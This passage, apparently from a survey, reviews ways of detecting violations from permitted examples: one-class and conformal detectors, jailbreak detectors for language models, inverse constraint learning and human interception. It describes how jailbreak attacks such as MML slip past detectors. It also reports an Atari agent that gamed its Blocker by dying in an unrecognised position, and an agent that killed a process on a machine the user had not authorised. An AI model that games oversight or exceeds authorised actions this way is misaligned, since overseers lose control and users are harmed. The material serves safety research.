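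A bell-shaped distribution in 1,024 dimensions shows how density can mislead. The density at the centre is about $e^{512}$ times that of a typical sample, yet almost every sample lies in a thin shell about $\sqrt{1024}=32$ units away, because small deviations in so many directions add up. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shell in real text. Of 10,000 safe prompts converted into *embeddings*, lists of 1,024 numbers that represent meaning, 90% lay in a thin shell around the average.

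Nalisnick and co-authors responded in 2019 with tests of *typicality*, which flag data whose density under the model is too high as well as too low. Other researchers divided the model's density by that of a second, more general model to cancel out features that make any image look likely. Ganguly and colleagues judge that these corrections still work poorly in high dimensions.

The same reversal appears in their own tests of simpler detectors. They scored each prompt by its distance from the centre of the safe data, adjusted for how widely the data vary in each direction. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, this score had an *AUROC* of 0.27. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random violation as more unusual than a random permitted case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At 0.27, the score usually rated the harmful instruction as more ordinary than the safe prompt.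 On offensive tweets, its AUROC was 0.73.

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed another remedy in 2018, called *outlier exposure*. They trained detectors on the familiar data and on a large collection of real but irrelevant data, such as assorted internet images. An image classifier, for example, learns to be confident on its own classes and to spread its probability evenly over them when it sees an outlier. A density model learns to rate its own data above the outliers, which reduced the problem with house numbers. The outliers used in training need not include the kind that the detector meets later.

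In Steinwart's terms, outlier exposure replaces a uniform reference distribution with a realistic one. Later work used generative models to write outliers close to the boundary. Ganguly and colleagues object that this again requires somebody to anticipate the threats. This is a reasonable objection, but a density threshold also contains a guess about violations, which is harder to see.

### Measuring how well a model can rebuild a case

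An *autoencoder* compresses each case into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. After training on permitted examples, it reconstructs similar cases well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the squared difference $\|\hat x-x\|^2$ between a case and its reconstruction can serve as the score.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, used this score to catch *jailbreaks*, inputs crafted to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Their detector, built for models that read both images and text, never trains on jailbreaks, but only its final stage trains on safe inputs alone. First, a simple classifier at each layer of the model, trained on 100 pairs of safe and plainly harmful inputs, estimates the probability that the input is unsafe. The autoencoder, fitted to 320 safe inputs, then receives these estimates.

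Across six kinds of jailbreak, the average AUROC on three models was between 0.97 and 0.98. However, the method needed harmful examples to identify what to measure before permitted examples could set the limit. In an earlier set of tests in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the layer classifiers, which had been trained with harmful examples, and fed the autoencoder the model's raw internal activity. AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48, worse than guessing.

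Liang and colleagues found that, on all three models, adding plainly harmful examples to the autoencoder's training improved detection of one attack, MML, but worsened detection of another, JOOD.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* uses held-out permitted examples to set a threshold that guarantees a limit on the rate of false alarms. A developer sorts the scores of $n$ held-out cases and takes the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest as the threshold. If a new permitted case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ possible ranks, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most $\alpha$. With 99 held-out cases and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, and five of the hundred possible ranks lie above it.

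A stricter limit on the false-alarm rate, α, requires more examples of permitted behaviour. The minimum is $1/\alpha-1$, which is 19 for a rate of 5% and 1,999 for a rate of 0.05%. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many violations the detector misses. At a 5% limit, a detector that assigned random scores would satisfy the guarantee but catch only about 5% of violations.

### Detecting robot failures from successes alone

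In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) combined one-class scores with conformal thresholds in FAIL-Detect, a system for robots that learn tasks by imitating human demonstrations. Even on the simple task of placing a square nut on a peg, one robot at different times dropped the nut early or late, tilted it in several ways, or never picked it up. Collecting examples of every such failure would be hard.

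At each step the system calculates a score from the camera images and the robot's position, and for some scores from its planned movements too. Xu and colleagues tried nine scores. Their own, logpZO, uses a neural network $f$ that learns from successful runs how to turn an observation $O$ into random bell-curve noise. For a new observation it calculates

$$Z=O+f(O,0),\qquad \text{score}=\|Z\|^2$$

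$Z$ looks like ordinary noise for a familiar observation but tends to be too long for an unfamiliar one. Random network distillation provides another score by training one network to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The copy is accurate only on data like the training data, so a large mismatch between the two outputs suggests that the observation is unfamiliar.

Scores rise and fall during a normal run, for instance when the robot grips an object, so FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that changes over time. It divides held-out successful runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each step $t$, and a scale $s_t$ that can be wider where successful runs vary more. For each run $j$ in the other group, the system finds the largest excess over the average at any step:

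$$D_j=\max_t\frac{\text{score}_{j,t}-\mu_t}{s_t}$$

The threshold at step $t$ is $\mu_t+h\,s_t$, where $h$ is the 95th percentile of these excesses. Because each $D_j$ covers a complete run, at most about 5% of successful runs should ever trigger a flag, provided conditions stay the same.

A changing threshold can raise flags much earlier. STAC, an existing method, compares successive batches of planned movements against a constant threshold. On the nut task, it raised flags at step 352 on average, although a successful run took about 151 steps. With the changing threshold, the average fell to step 119 and accuracy rose, though accuracy fell on some other tasks.

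Xu and colleagues tested four tasks in simulation, with 1,000 to 2,000 runs for most conditions, and two on a real two-armed robot, with 20 to 50 runs per condition. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 50%. The best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. If false alarms had stayed at the intended 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean the detector missed 43% of failures.

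Both averages use the best-performing score in each case. A developer with no failed runs could not have known which to pick, so a score chosen in advance would probably do worse. logpZO was the most consistent, ranking among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation. It was also fast enough to use while the robot moved, taking about 0.04 seconds per step on the nut task, compared with 1.45 for STAC.

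The thresholds still worked in simulation when the researchers shifted a camera by 10 centimetres partway through a run. In tests on a real robot, the researchers either crumpled the towel it had to fold and placed a blue spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green towel instead of the white and grey ones it had trained with. In some of these conditions, thresholds set from normal runs flagged nearly every successful run. The robot still folded the crumpled towel correctly in 58% of 50 attempts.

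Xu and colleagues note that successes in the changed conditions were often slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. That may justify some of the alarms, but a robot shouldn't stop just because a towel is a different colour. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but those runs have to be collected first. Small samples also weakened the guarantee. One threshold width came from only 12 runs, and even a limit set at the highest of 12 scores allows false alarms in up to 1 run in 13.

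### Judging text by its neighbours

Ganguly and colleagues applied the one-class idea to guard classifiers. They argue that harmful prompts, and jailbreaks in particular, must depart from normal language to work. Their detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions for AI assistants. Three text encoders each turn a prompt into an embedding, and the detector then measures where the prompt lies relative to the safe ones.

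The detector calculates four numbers per encoder. For *precision* and *density*, it draws a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's $k$ nearest safe neighbours. Precision records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and density counts how many it falls inside. For *recall* and *coverage*, the detector draws a ball around the new prompt, large enough to reach its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test. Recall is the share of safe prompts inside that ball, and coverage records whether the ball contains any. A one-class support vector machine or a density model, fitted to safe prompts only, turns the twelve numbers into a final score.

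The main measure is meant to be the share of safe text that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of harmful text. The results vary widely between benchmarks. In the table, each range covers the two versions of T3, and the last column gives the best result from a detector trained on harmful examples.

| Benchmark | Harmful text | T3 | Best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
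| OffensEval | Offensive tweets | 2.0–2.5% | 51.7% |
| Davidson | Hate speech and offensive tweets | 3.5–3.7% | 10.7% |
| AdvBench | Harmful instructions | 15.8–17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | Requests for misuse | 45.4–53.6% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench | Requests for harmful behaviour | 58.5–67.0% | 36.0% |
| XSTest | Short, plainly worded unsafe questions | 81.4–87.6% | 73.8% |

The published figures fit a different definition better. They seem to be the share of harmful text the detector misses when it flags 5% of safe text. In one test with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, the figure is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. In another, 4.35% is 2 of 46 harmful prompts but cannot be a share of the 250 safe ones. Lower is better on either definition. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean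 about 500,000 false alarms, too many for people to review.

The low error rates also depend on which prompts are tested together. When Ganguly and colleagues used only precision and density, which compare a prompt with the safe collection alone, the error rate rose from roughly 1–2% to 20–35%. Recall and coverage work well when a test batch contains many harmful prompts from one benchmark. Those prompts are close together, so the balls around them are small and contain no safe prompts.

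A single harmful prompt in a batch of ordinary ones would have no similar prompts nearby. Its ball would have to extend to ordinary prompts and would therefore include a normal share of the safe collection, so its recall and coverage would look typical. Since real traffic contains few violations, the 20–35% range may better indicate performance in use.

The choice of encoder also affects the error. In a test with a larger, 4-billion-parameter encoder, the error figure on OffensEval was 31–41%, compared with 2.0–2.5% in the main experiment.

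### Recognising harm or recognising the dataset

In most of these tests, the harmful text came from a benchmark and the safe text came from the collections that supplied the training prompts. For example, OffensEval consists of tweets, while the safe prompts are instructions to an assistant, so a detector that had only learned to recognise tweets would score almost perfectly. The safe half of the test did not include OffensEval's inoffensive tweets, which would have revealed the problem if the detector had flagged them too.

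The results fit this explanation. T3 does best on tweets and worst on XSTest, whose harmful questions are short and plainly worded, like many ordinary requests to an assistant. Ganguly and colleagues also report that nearly every method can separate mathematics problems from text about cooking or philosophy. Neither kind of text contains anything harmful, so those methods are recognising a topic.

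Another of their tests took its safe and harmful text from the same dataset, in which people had compared pairs of answers from an AI assistant. The preferred answers counted as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method did noticeably better than guessing. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, because many preferred answers also contained profanity and the two sets were almost identical. That is a fair defence, and a rejected answer may also be just less helpful rather than harmful. So the test does not prove that T3 recognises only the source of a text, but it leaves the good results on tweets without support from a comparison in which safe and harmful text share a source.

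OR-Bench partly addresses this objection because its safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark, which makes their source less of a clue. It was built to measure over-refusal, and its safe prompts sound risky enough that language models often refuse them. Such prompts are *boundary examples*, permitted cases that closely resemble violations. T3 achieved an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, well above chance, with an error figure of 22–25%. Llama Guard, a classifier trained on harmful examples, had a lower error figure of 14.8%.

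For this test, however, the researchers refitted T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. The result suggests that permitted examples can define a difficult boundary when they lie close to it. It does not show how the version trained on ordinary instructions would treat the same prompts.

### Unusual but permitted, ordinary but forbidden

One-class methods can flag permitted inputs that look unusual and miss forbidden ones that look ordinary. Liang and colleagues tested for the first error by giving their detector questions about art, computer science and mathematics, which were unlike its training data. On one model, these questions had average anomaly scores of 0.03, 0.10 and 0.11, respectively. Ordinary safe inputs averaged 0.10, and attacks averaged between 0.48 and 0.90. The detector evidently did not flag questions just for being on a new topic, probably because its layer classifiers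 had already discarded most information unrelated to harm.

Averages can still hide individual mistakes. A harmless request for Python code to reproduce a figure scored higher than an MML attack. The attack showed the model a mirrored image and a scrambled list of words, which together spelled out a request to break into someone's digital assistant. Requests to decode a puzzle are common and harmless, and the hidden instruction had little effect on the scores.

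MML also shows that a detector with a good AUROC can fail completely at a low false-alarm rate. On the same model, the detector's AUROC for this attack was 0.96, but it caught none of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the threshold set to flag about 10% of safe inputs, it caught more than nine in ten. Across all six attacks and the three models, the average share caught at 1% false alarms was between 49% and 76%. AUROC also varied with the choice of safe data. In the earlier tests by Liang and colleagues, it averaged 0.9999 with one set of safe test inputs and 0.97 to 0.98 with another.

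A benchmark can also reward a detector for flagging unusual but permitted behaviour. Ganguly and colleagues ran a test on WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts, and counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled harmful or used an adversarial style. The collection includes harmless prompts written in that style, so false alarms on those would have counted as successes.

Ordinary-looking violations are the more serious problem for an absolute rule. The claim that attacks must look strange is true of attacks that rely on odd characters or elaborate role play, but not of a plainly worded harmful question or an agent acting without permission. In the incident at OpenAI, killing a process on virtual machine 5 took the same kind of command as killing one on machine 1. The user had authorised only one of them, so a detector given the commands but not the user's instructions could not have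 identified the unauthorised one.

Ganguly and colleagues suggest using T3 as a quick screen and sending borderline prompts to a model that can reason about intent. Such a second check can clear many false alarms. But if it reviews only what the screen flags, it can't catch violations that looked ordinary enough to pass the screen.

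## Inferring prohibitions from what people avoid or stop

One-class methods use only what people did. A developer who also knows what people were trying to achieve can learn from the options they passed up. Suppose a company's engineers often need to free up disk space quickly, but they always take twenty minutes to copy an old database's backups to a separate storage volume before deleting the database. Deleting it immediately would be faster, so they probably follow a rule against deleting a database before copying its backups. *Inverse constraint learning* infers prohibitions from choices like this. People also reveal rules more directly when they stop a system from doing something.

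### Cheaper routes as violation examples

A *demonstration* is a recording of a person, or a well-behaved system, carrying out a task. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the demonstrator took the best route the rules allowed, as measured by something like distance, time or energy. Any better route to the same goal must therefore break a rule, or the demonstrator would have taken it. A computer can generate these better routes and use them as examples of violations, without anyone following them.

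Suppose a robot on a square grid has to move two cells to the right. The straight route has length 2, but the demonstrator steps diagonally up and then diagonally down, a distance of about 2.83. The middle cell is the only one on the straight route that the demonstrator didn't visit, so it must be forbidden.

Longer routes give weaker evidence, because any of several cells might be the forbidden one. Let $O(z)$ be 1 if cell $z$ is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. Each demonstrated route and each cheaper route then adds one condition:

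$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstrated route}}O(z)=0\qquad\qquad\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper route}}O(z)\ge 1$$

Chou and colleagues illustrate this on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Each cell is either allowed or forbidden, so there are $2^{25}$ candidate forbidden sets, or about 34 million. The table shows how many remain after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrations | Sets that also fit the cheaper routes |
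|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four demonstrations cross 17 cells, which leaves $2^8=256$ ways to label the other eight. Because the demonstrations never take the more efficient routes, we can prove that six of those eight are forbidden. Every more efficient route through either of the last two cells also passes through the other or through one of the six, so the data show only that at least one of the two is forbidden, and no further task on this grid could settle which.

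On a small grid, a computer can list every route that scores better than the demonstrated one. A car or a robot arm has infinitely many such routes, so Chou and colleagues sample them. Their program starts from one better-scoring route, changes it by a random amount in a random direction, keeps the result if it still scores better than the demonstration and is physically possible, and repeats. It often changes only a short stretch of the demonstration, because a violation is easier to locate when most of the route is known to be safe.

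Even with unlimited sampling, the method can prove a cell forbidden only if it lies within one step of the edge of the forbidden region. A route that goes deeper usually crosses the edge too, and one forbidden cell is enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided that route. A straight-line demonstration reveals nothing about prohibitions when the demonstrator is minimizing distance, since no shorter route exists.

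### Which prohibition explains the most

When several forbidden sets fit the data, a developer needs a way to choose between them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank prohibitions by how much less surprising each would make the demonstrations. They assume that people usually, but not always, choose good routes, so that a route $\xi$ with reward $R(\xi)$ has probability

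$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all allowed routes. A prohibition removes some routes from that sum and makes the rest more likely. If it removes routes that people would otherwise have taken with probability $p$, and none of the $N$ demonstrations breaks it, the demonstrations become $1/(1-p)^N$ times as likely.

Suppose half of all walkers would normally cut across a room, but ten walkers in a row go round the edge. A ban on crossing the middle makes those ten walks $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as likely as they would be without a ban. A ban on a corner that only 1% of walkers would have visited makes them just 1.1 times as likely, so the walks are only weak evidence for it.

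By this measure alone, the best answer would be to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one prohibition at a time, choosing the one that removes the most probability, and stopping when the next would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. The resulting list is short but not always the shortest possible. After any number of additions, it removes at least 63% of the probability that the best list of the same length would remove. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version with an explicit penalty for each added prohibition.

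Scobee and Sastry tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They first estimated people's ordinary preferences from walks through the empty space, then looked for prohibitions that explained how their paths changed when the obstacle was there. The method found the obstacle, but it missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and marked three free cells as prohibited. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle but probably added more false prohibitions.

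The method also works only if every demonstration obeys the rule, because it never forbids anything that a demonstrator did. If an engineer had skipped the backup copy in just one of a thousand recorded cases, a program using this method could not infer that skipping it is forbidden.

### Treating only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour as safe

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) take a more cautious approach that does not require knowing what each demonstrator wanted. They describe each demonstrator's behaviour using averages of chosen features, and assume that each rule limits a weighted sum of those averages.

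Suppose one safe driver averages 40 km/h and stays 3 seconds behind the car in front, while another averages 50 km/h and stays 5 seconds behind. If each driver's averages are plotted as a point, a system that picks one of the two styles at random for each trip has averages on the line between the two points. If both drivers satisfy a limit on a weighted sum of these averages, so does every point on that line. With more drivers, the safe region becomes the smallest convex shape containing all their points. This is the closure rule for half-planes, applied to averages of behaviour instead of single cases.

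Lindner and colleagues prove that any behaviour in this region is safe as long as the demonstrators were safe, even if they were unskilled. They also prove that no region larger than this one has the same guarantee, because for any behaviour outside this one, some set of rules fits every demonstration but forbids that behaviour.

In a driving simulator, the system learned from left and right turns at a junction and then drove straight on without breaking the hidden rules. It remained safe when aggressive drivers replaced the defensive ones in the training data. However, it needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well, and when it could not find a plan inside the safe region, the car stood still before the junction.

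The guarantee depends on the features. If the only feature is a car's average position across the road, passing an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time gives the same average as driving straight into it. A limit on average position can't distinguish these cases, so the developer has to include a feature that measures collisions. The theory also concerns averages over many runs, whereas an absolute rule applies to every run. A limit on an average matches an absolute rule only when the limit is zero and the feature counts violations directly.

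In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) turned this idea into rules that people can read. Their program draws boxes around the demonstrated feature values and writes the space outside them as a formula. They argue that the boxes together form a convex region, but a union of boxes can be L-shaped, which is not convex, so Lindner's guarantee does not apply.

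The learned rules also depended heavily on the task they were learned from. For a simulated robot that can only turn and move forwards or backwards, rules learned from pushing a box cut its reward for driving to a goal from 13.9 to 0.5. Rules learned from driving to a goal were too loose for pushing, and roughly doubled the violation score, from 26.2 to 54.5.

### Demonstrations from several tasks

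Comparing what experts do on different tasks can show whether they avoid an action because it is generally prohibited or because one task gave them no reason to do it. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is serving food or clearing the table. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to motivate a method that looks for one constraint to explain experts' behaviour on many tasks.

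The method starts with a guess at the constraint and trains a controller for each task to earn as much reward as it can under that guess. Some controllers find high-reward behaviour that the experts avoided. The program then chooses a new constraint that penalises the controllers' behaviour as heavily as possible while still permitting the experts', and trains the controllers again. If one expert avoided a place but another crossed it, the new constraint has to allow crossing it.

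Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using expert routes for ten combinations of start and goal. A model trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate models and combining their outputs did not work either. A single model trained on all ten tasks recovered roughly the correct walls, and the robot matched the experts' safety and performance without entering the real maze during training.

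According to the theory, determining the constraint everywhere requires as many distinct expert behaviours as there are combinations of place and action. On a 25-cell grid with eight possible moves, that is 200 behaviours, each of which must reach the limit the constraint sets. Kim and colleagues therefore aim only for good average behaviour on new tasks drawn from the same source. That is a reasonable aim for a household robot, but the average can be good even if behaviour on one unusual task is disastrous.

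They also criticise Lindner's method because it only recombines old behaviour and may do badly on a new task. This is a real drawback, but Kim's method can permit new behaviour only by assuming that the expert's goal and the possible forms of the constraint are known.

### A prohibition can depend on who demonstrated it

People avoid both a failure and the situations that lead to it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that inverse constraint learning therefore recovers the states from which failure is inevitable. Those states depend on how the demonstrator's system moves.

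Suppose the demonstrators' cars need 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The demonstrators never drive at that speed within 25 metres of a wall, so the learned constraint forbids doing so. A loaded lorry that needs 50 metres to stop could obey this constraint and still hit the wall, while a car with better brakes would have to brake earlier than necessary.

A constraint of this form suits a filter on the same kind of robot, such as the one that protected the bag of sweets. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim's method to train functions that keep a system inside a safe region.

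### Learning the dynamics as well as the rule

Chou and colleagues' sampling method requires exact equations for how the system moves. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removes this requirement by fitting a model of the system's movement to the safe demonstrations.

Their program picks many points along the demonstrations and, from each, tries 64 random variations on the expert's next 24 actions inside the learned model. It scores each variation by the reward earned during those steps plus an estimate of the reward still to come. If a variation scores higher than the expert's actions, the program treats it as a violation. A neural network then learns to forbid these variations while permitting the demonstrations. An additional training term checks whether the proposed constraint would explain the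 expert's choices.

On four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method, scored 0.43 despite also receiving recordings that might include violations. For this comparison, every method marked as forbidden the 15% of positions it rated worst, a share that a developer would have to guess.

Zhang and colleagues also used five simulated robots, each with a hidden rule. The table gives the average number of steps that broke the rule in runs of up to 1,000 steps, over ten repetitions. The last column comes from a test in which a network also had to learn the goal from examples of reward.

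| Robot and forbidden behaviour | ICSDICE | New method, goal known | New method, goal learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, moving too fast | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Four-legged, turning its joints too fast | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| One-legged, bending its foot too far | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Two-legged runner, going too far back | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Two-legged walker, moving too fast | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

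With a known goal, the new method beat ICSDICE on all five robots, by 35% to 97%. None of the averages was zero, so these constraints would not satisfy an absolute rule. The constraint came from safe data only, but the researchers then used it to filter a mix of safe and possibly unsafe behaviour, and trained the final controllers on the filtered data.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a method that estimates how safe each state is, including states that no expert visited, without reconstructing the rule.

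### When the goal is unknown or the demonstrator makes mistakes

The last column of the table shows how much these methods depend on knowing the goal. With a learned goal, violations rose on every robot, and on two of them the new method did worse than ICSDICE had. The method relies on how the reward responds to small changes in action, and a network can predict the reward well but get that response wrong. Training the network to match the true rates of change reduced violations on all five robots, but that requires a formula for the goal, which the developer lacked.

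The learner also has to guess the goal of the engineers who make backups. They may copy files out of habit, or because an auditor wants a second copy. A learner that assumes they care only about speed would mistake the habit for a rule against skipping the copy.

A demonstrator who overlooks a legitimate shortcut causes the same error. Chou and colleagues tested this with people in a driving simulator. They treated any route more than 10% better than the human's as certainly forbidden and assigned lower probabilities to smaller improvements, such as one half for a 5% improvement. The learned map was the least accurate in their experiments. When Kim and colleagues added random errors to their experts' actions, their method no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the resulting controller was as safe as the expert and earned more reward.

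Demonstrators who follow the rule but lack skill mostly cause false alarms, which are a nuisance. Demonstrators who break the rule cause misses, because the learner then treats the violation as permitted. For an absolute rule, it is therefore more important for demonstrators to be safe than efficient.

### Places nobody had reason to visit

Demonstrations reveal a prohibition only where somebody would otherwise have benefited from breaking it. Scobee and Sastry tested a method for inferring rules from demonstrations in a simulation where agents crossed a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. One of the rules banned diagonal moves up and to the left. The method never found this rule, because no sensible route to the right would have used that move.

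When the demonstrations don't show whether a place is forbidden, the methods make opposite assumptions. Scobee and Sastry's method permits it until the data give a reason to forbid it, while Lindner's forbids it until someone demonstrates otherwise. Baert and colleagues also start by forbidding it, but then delete rules that a learning agent rarely breaks during training, on the grounds that such rules are probably not real. This makes the list of rules easier to read, but a deleted rule that had no effect on the current task may matter for a later one.

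Deletions like the one at PocketOS can fall into this gap. If no engineer ever had anything to gain by deleting the volume that held both the data and the backups, even perfect records wouldn't show that deleting it was forbidden. A learner that permits actions absent from the records would allow that deletion, and one that forbids them would also block a lot of harmless work.

### Stopping an action before it happens

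In interception, a person watches a system that is still learning and blocks any dangerous action before it takes effect. Each block provides a real example of an attempted violation, and no harm occurs.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this on three Atari games. At each step, a human overseer saw the screen and the agent's proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers used the record of blocked and allowed actions to train an image classifier, the Blocker, which took over from the human. They set its threshold low to avoid missing catastrophic actions, which meant it also blocked more safe ones.

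Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so the researchers chose an outcome to forbid in each game. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused the forbidden outcome more than 10,000 times in each game.

With oversight, the agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without any catastrophes. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

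For comparison, other agents received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked their actions. Their rate of catastrophes fell but never reached zero. In Pong, this was because agents that had learned to avoid the forbidden zone stopped seeing examples of the penalty, and with further training they gradually forgot what they had learned. The probability that a trained agent would choose the catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. A separate checker that stays in place after training avoids this problem.

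### The agent that found a gap

Results were worse in Road Runner because the agent could benefit from a catastrophe. Dying at the right moment let it replay part of the first level, where it could score more points than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the agent from doing this in the usual way, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently did not recognise this as a catastrophe because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

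The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. Without oversight, the agent died an average of 0.005 times per frame. The first Blocker reduced this to 0.002, and the retrained one to 0.0001. A few human errors had therefore caused most of the deaths under the first Blocker, but with corrected labels the agent still died about once every 10,000 frames.

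This failure comes from the agent's search as well as from gaps in coverage. An agent that tries millions of actions and keeps whatever earns points is in effect searching for the Blocker's mistakes, even if nobody designed it to. A low miss rate on the human overseer's records is therefore weak evidence of how well the Blocker will handle the cases the agent eventually finds.

### How much human time it takes

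Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour with a simple formula:

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one action, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes needed for training, and $\rho$ is the number of actions the person must watch per attempted catastrophe. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours of the person's time.

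The estimate was low only because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If training had started with such an agent, someone would have had to watch it for 110 days to teach the Blocker a very simple rule. The estimate for Montezuma's Revenge is at least a year, since an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from.

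Human oversight of a modern agent is expensive for a company because the agent already behaves well nearly all the time, so there are few dangerous actions to learn from. Saunders and colleagues suggest calling on a person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar or dangerous situation. They note that the program deciding when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is much the same problem as building the Blocker.

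### Whether the overseer notices in time

The Atari experiments made the overseer's job easy. The researchers slowed the games down, two of them acted as overseers, and they chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. Many failures can't be avoided that late. In Pong, for example, the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames before the agent loses the point.

Real overseers can also miss dangers in plain view, as most of the paid testers did in Anthropic's staged test. A Blocker trained on their decisions would have learned to permit dangerous commands, because this method treats every action that nobody stops as permitted.

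Later work has mostly used interventions to train the agent itself. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) combines interventions with recordings of people doing the task, and describes related work in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a safer program. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews more recent methods for robots. One of them, RLIF, gives the robot a negative reward when a person takes over, so the person has to recognise trouble but need not respond to it especially well. HIL-SERL stores the person's corrections and trains on them repeatedly.

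*UniIntervene++* goes further and trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand back control, with a human as backup. Its aim is partly efficiency, since people take over from robots that are stuck as well as those about to cause damage. Combining both kinds of intervention is sensible for teaching a task, but it causes false alarms when learning a prohibition unless the overseer also records the reason for each intervention.

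Interception also teaches nothing about catastrophes the agent never attempts while someone is watching. Saunders and colleagues propose using agents that explore aggressively early on, so they run into many kinds of danger while the overseer is still there. They add that such an agent could first learn to seek out catastrophes in a simulation.

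## Simulated and imagined violations

A simulator lets a system break a rule without hurting anyone. It can be a program that engineers write by hand, a world model fitted to recordings, or a language model that makes up the replies of software tools. Any of these can produce many examples of violations, but the examples are useful only if a simulated action has the same outcome as it would in reality.

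### Crashes in driving simulators

Developers of self-driving cars rely heavily on simulators because the physics of driving is well understood and nobody can stage fatal crashes on public roads. Some simulations are based on real crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), John Scanlon and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had caused the crash and avoided every collision. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to react, avoiding 82% of the collisions and reducing the severity of another 10%. In the remaining 8%, another car hit it from behind, as in the original crash.

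Reconstructions include only crashes that human drivers have had, and a driverless car may fail in other ways. Shuo Feng and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), instead trained the surrounding traffic to cause trouble. The simulated cars learned when a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, was most likely to lead to a crash. Since this makes crashes artificially common, each one receives a weight:

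$$w=\frac{\text{probability of the manoeuvre in ordinary traffic}}{\text{probability of the manoeuvre in the simulator}}$$

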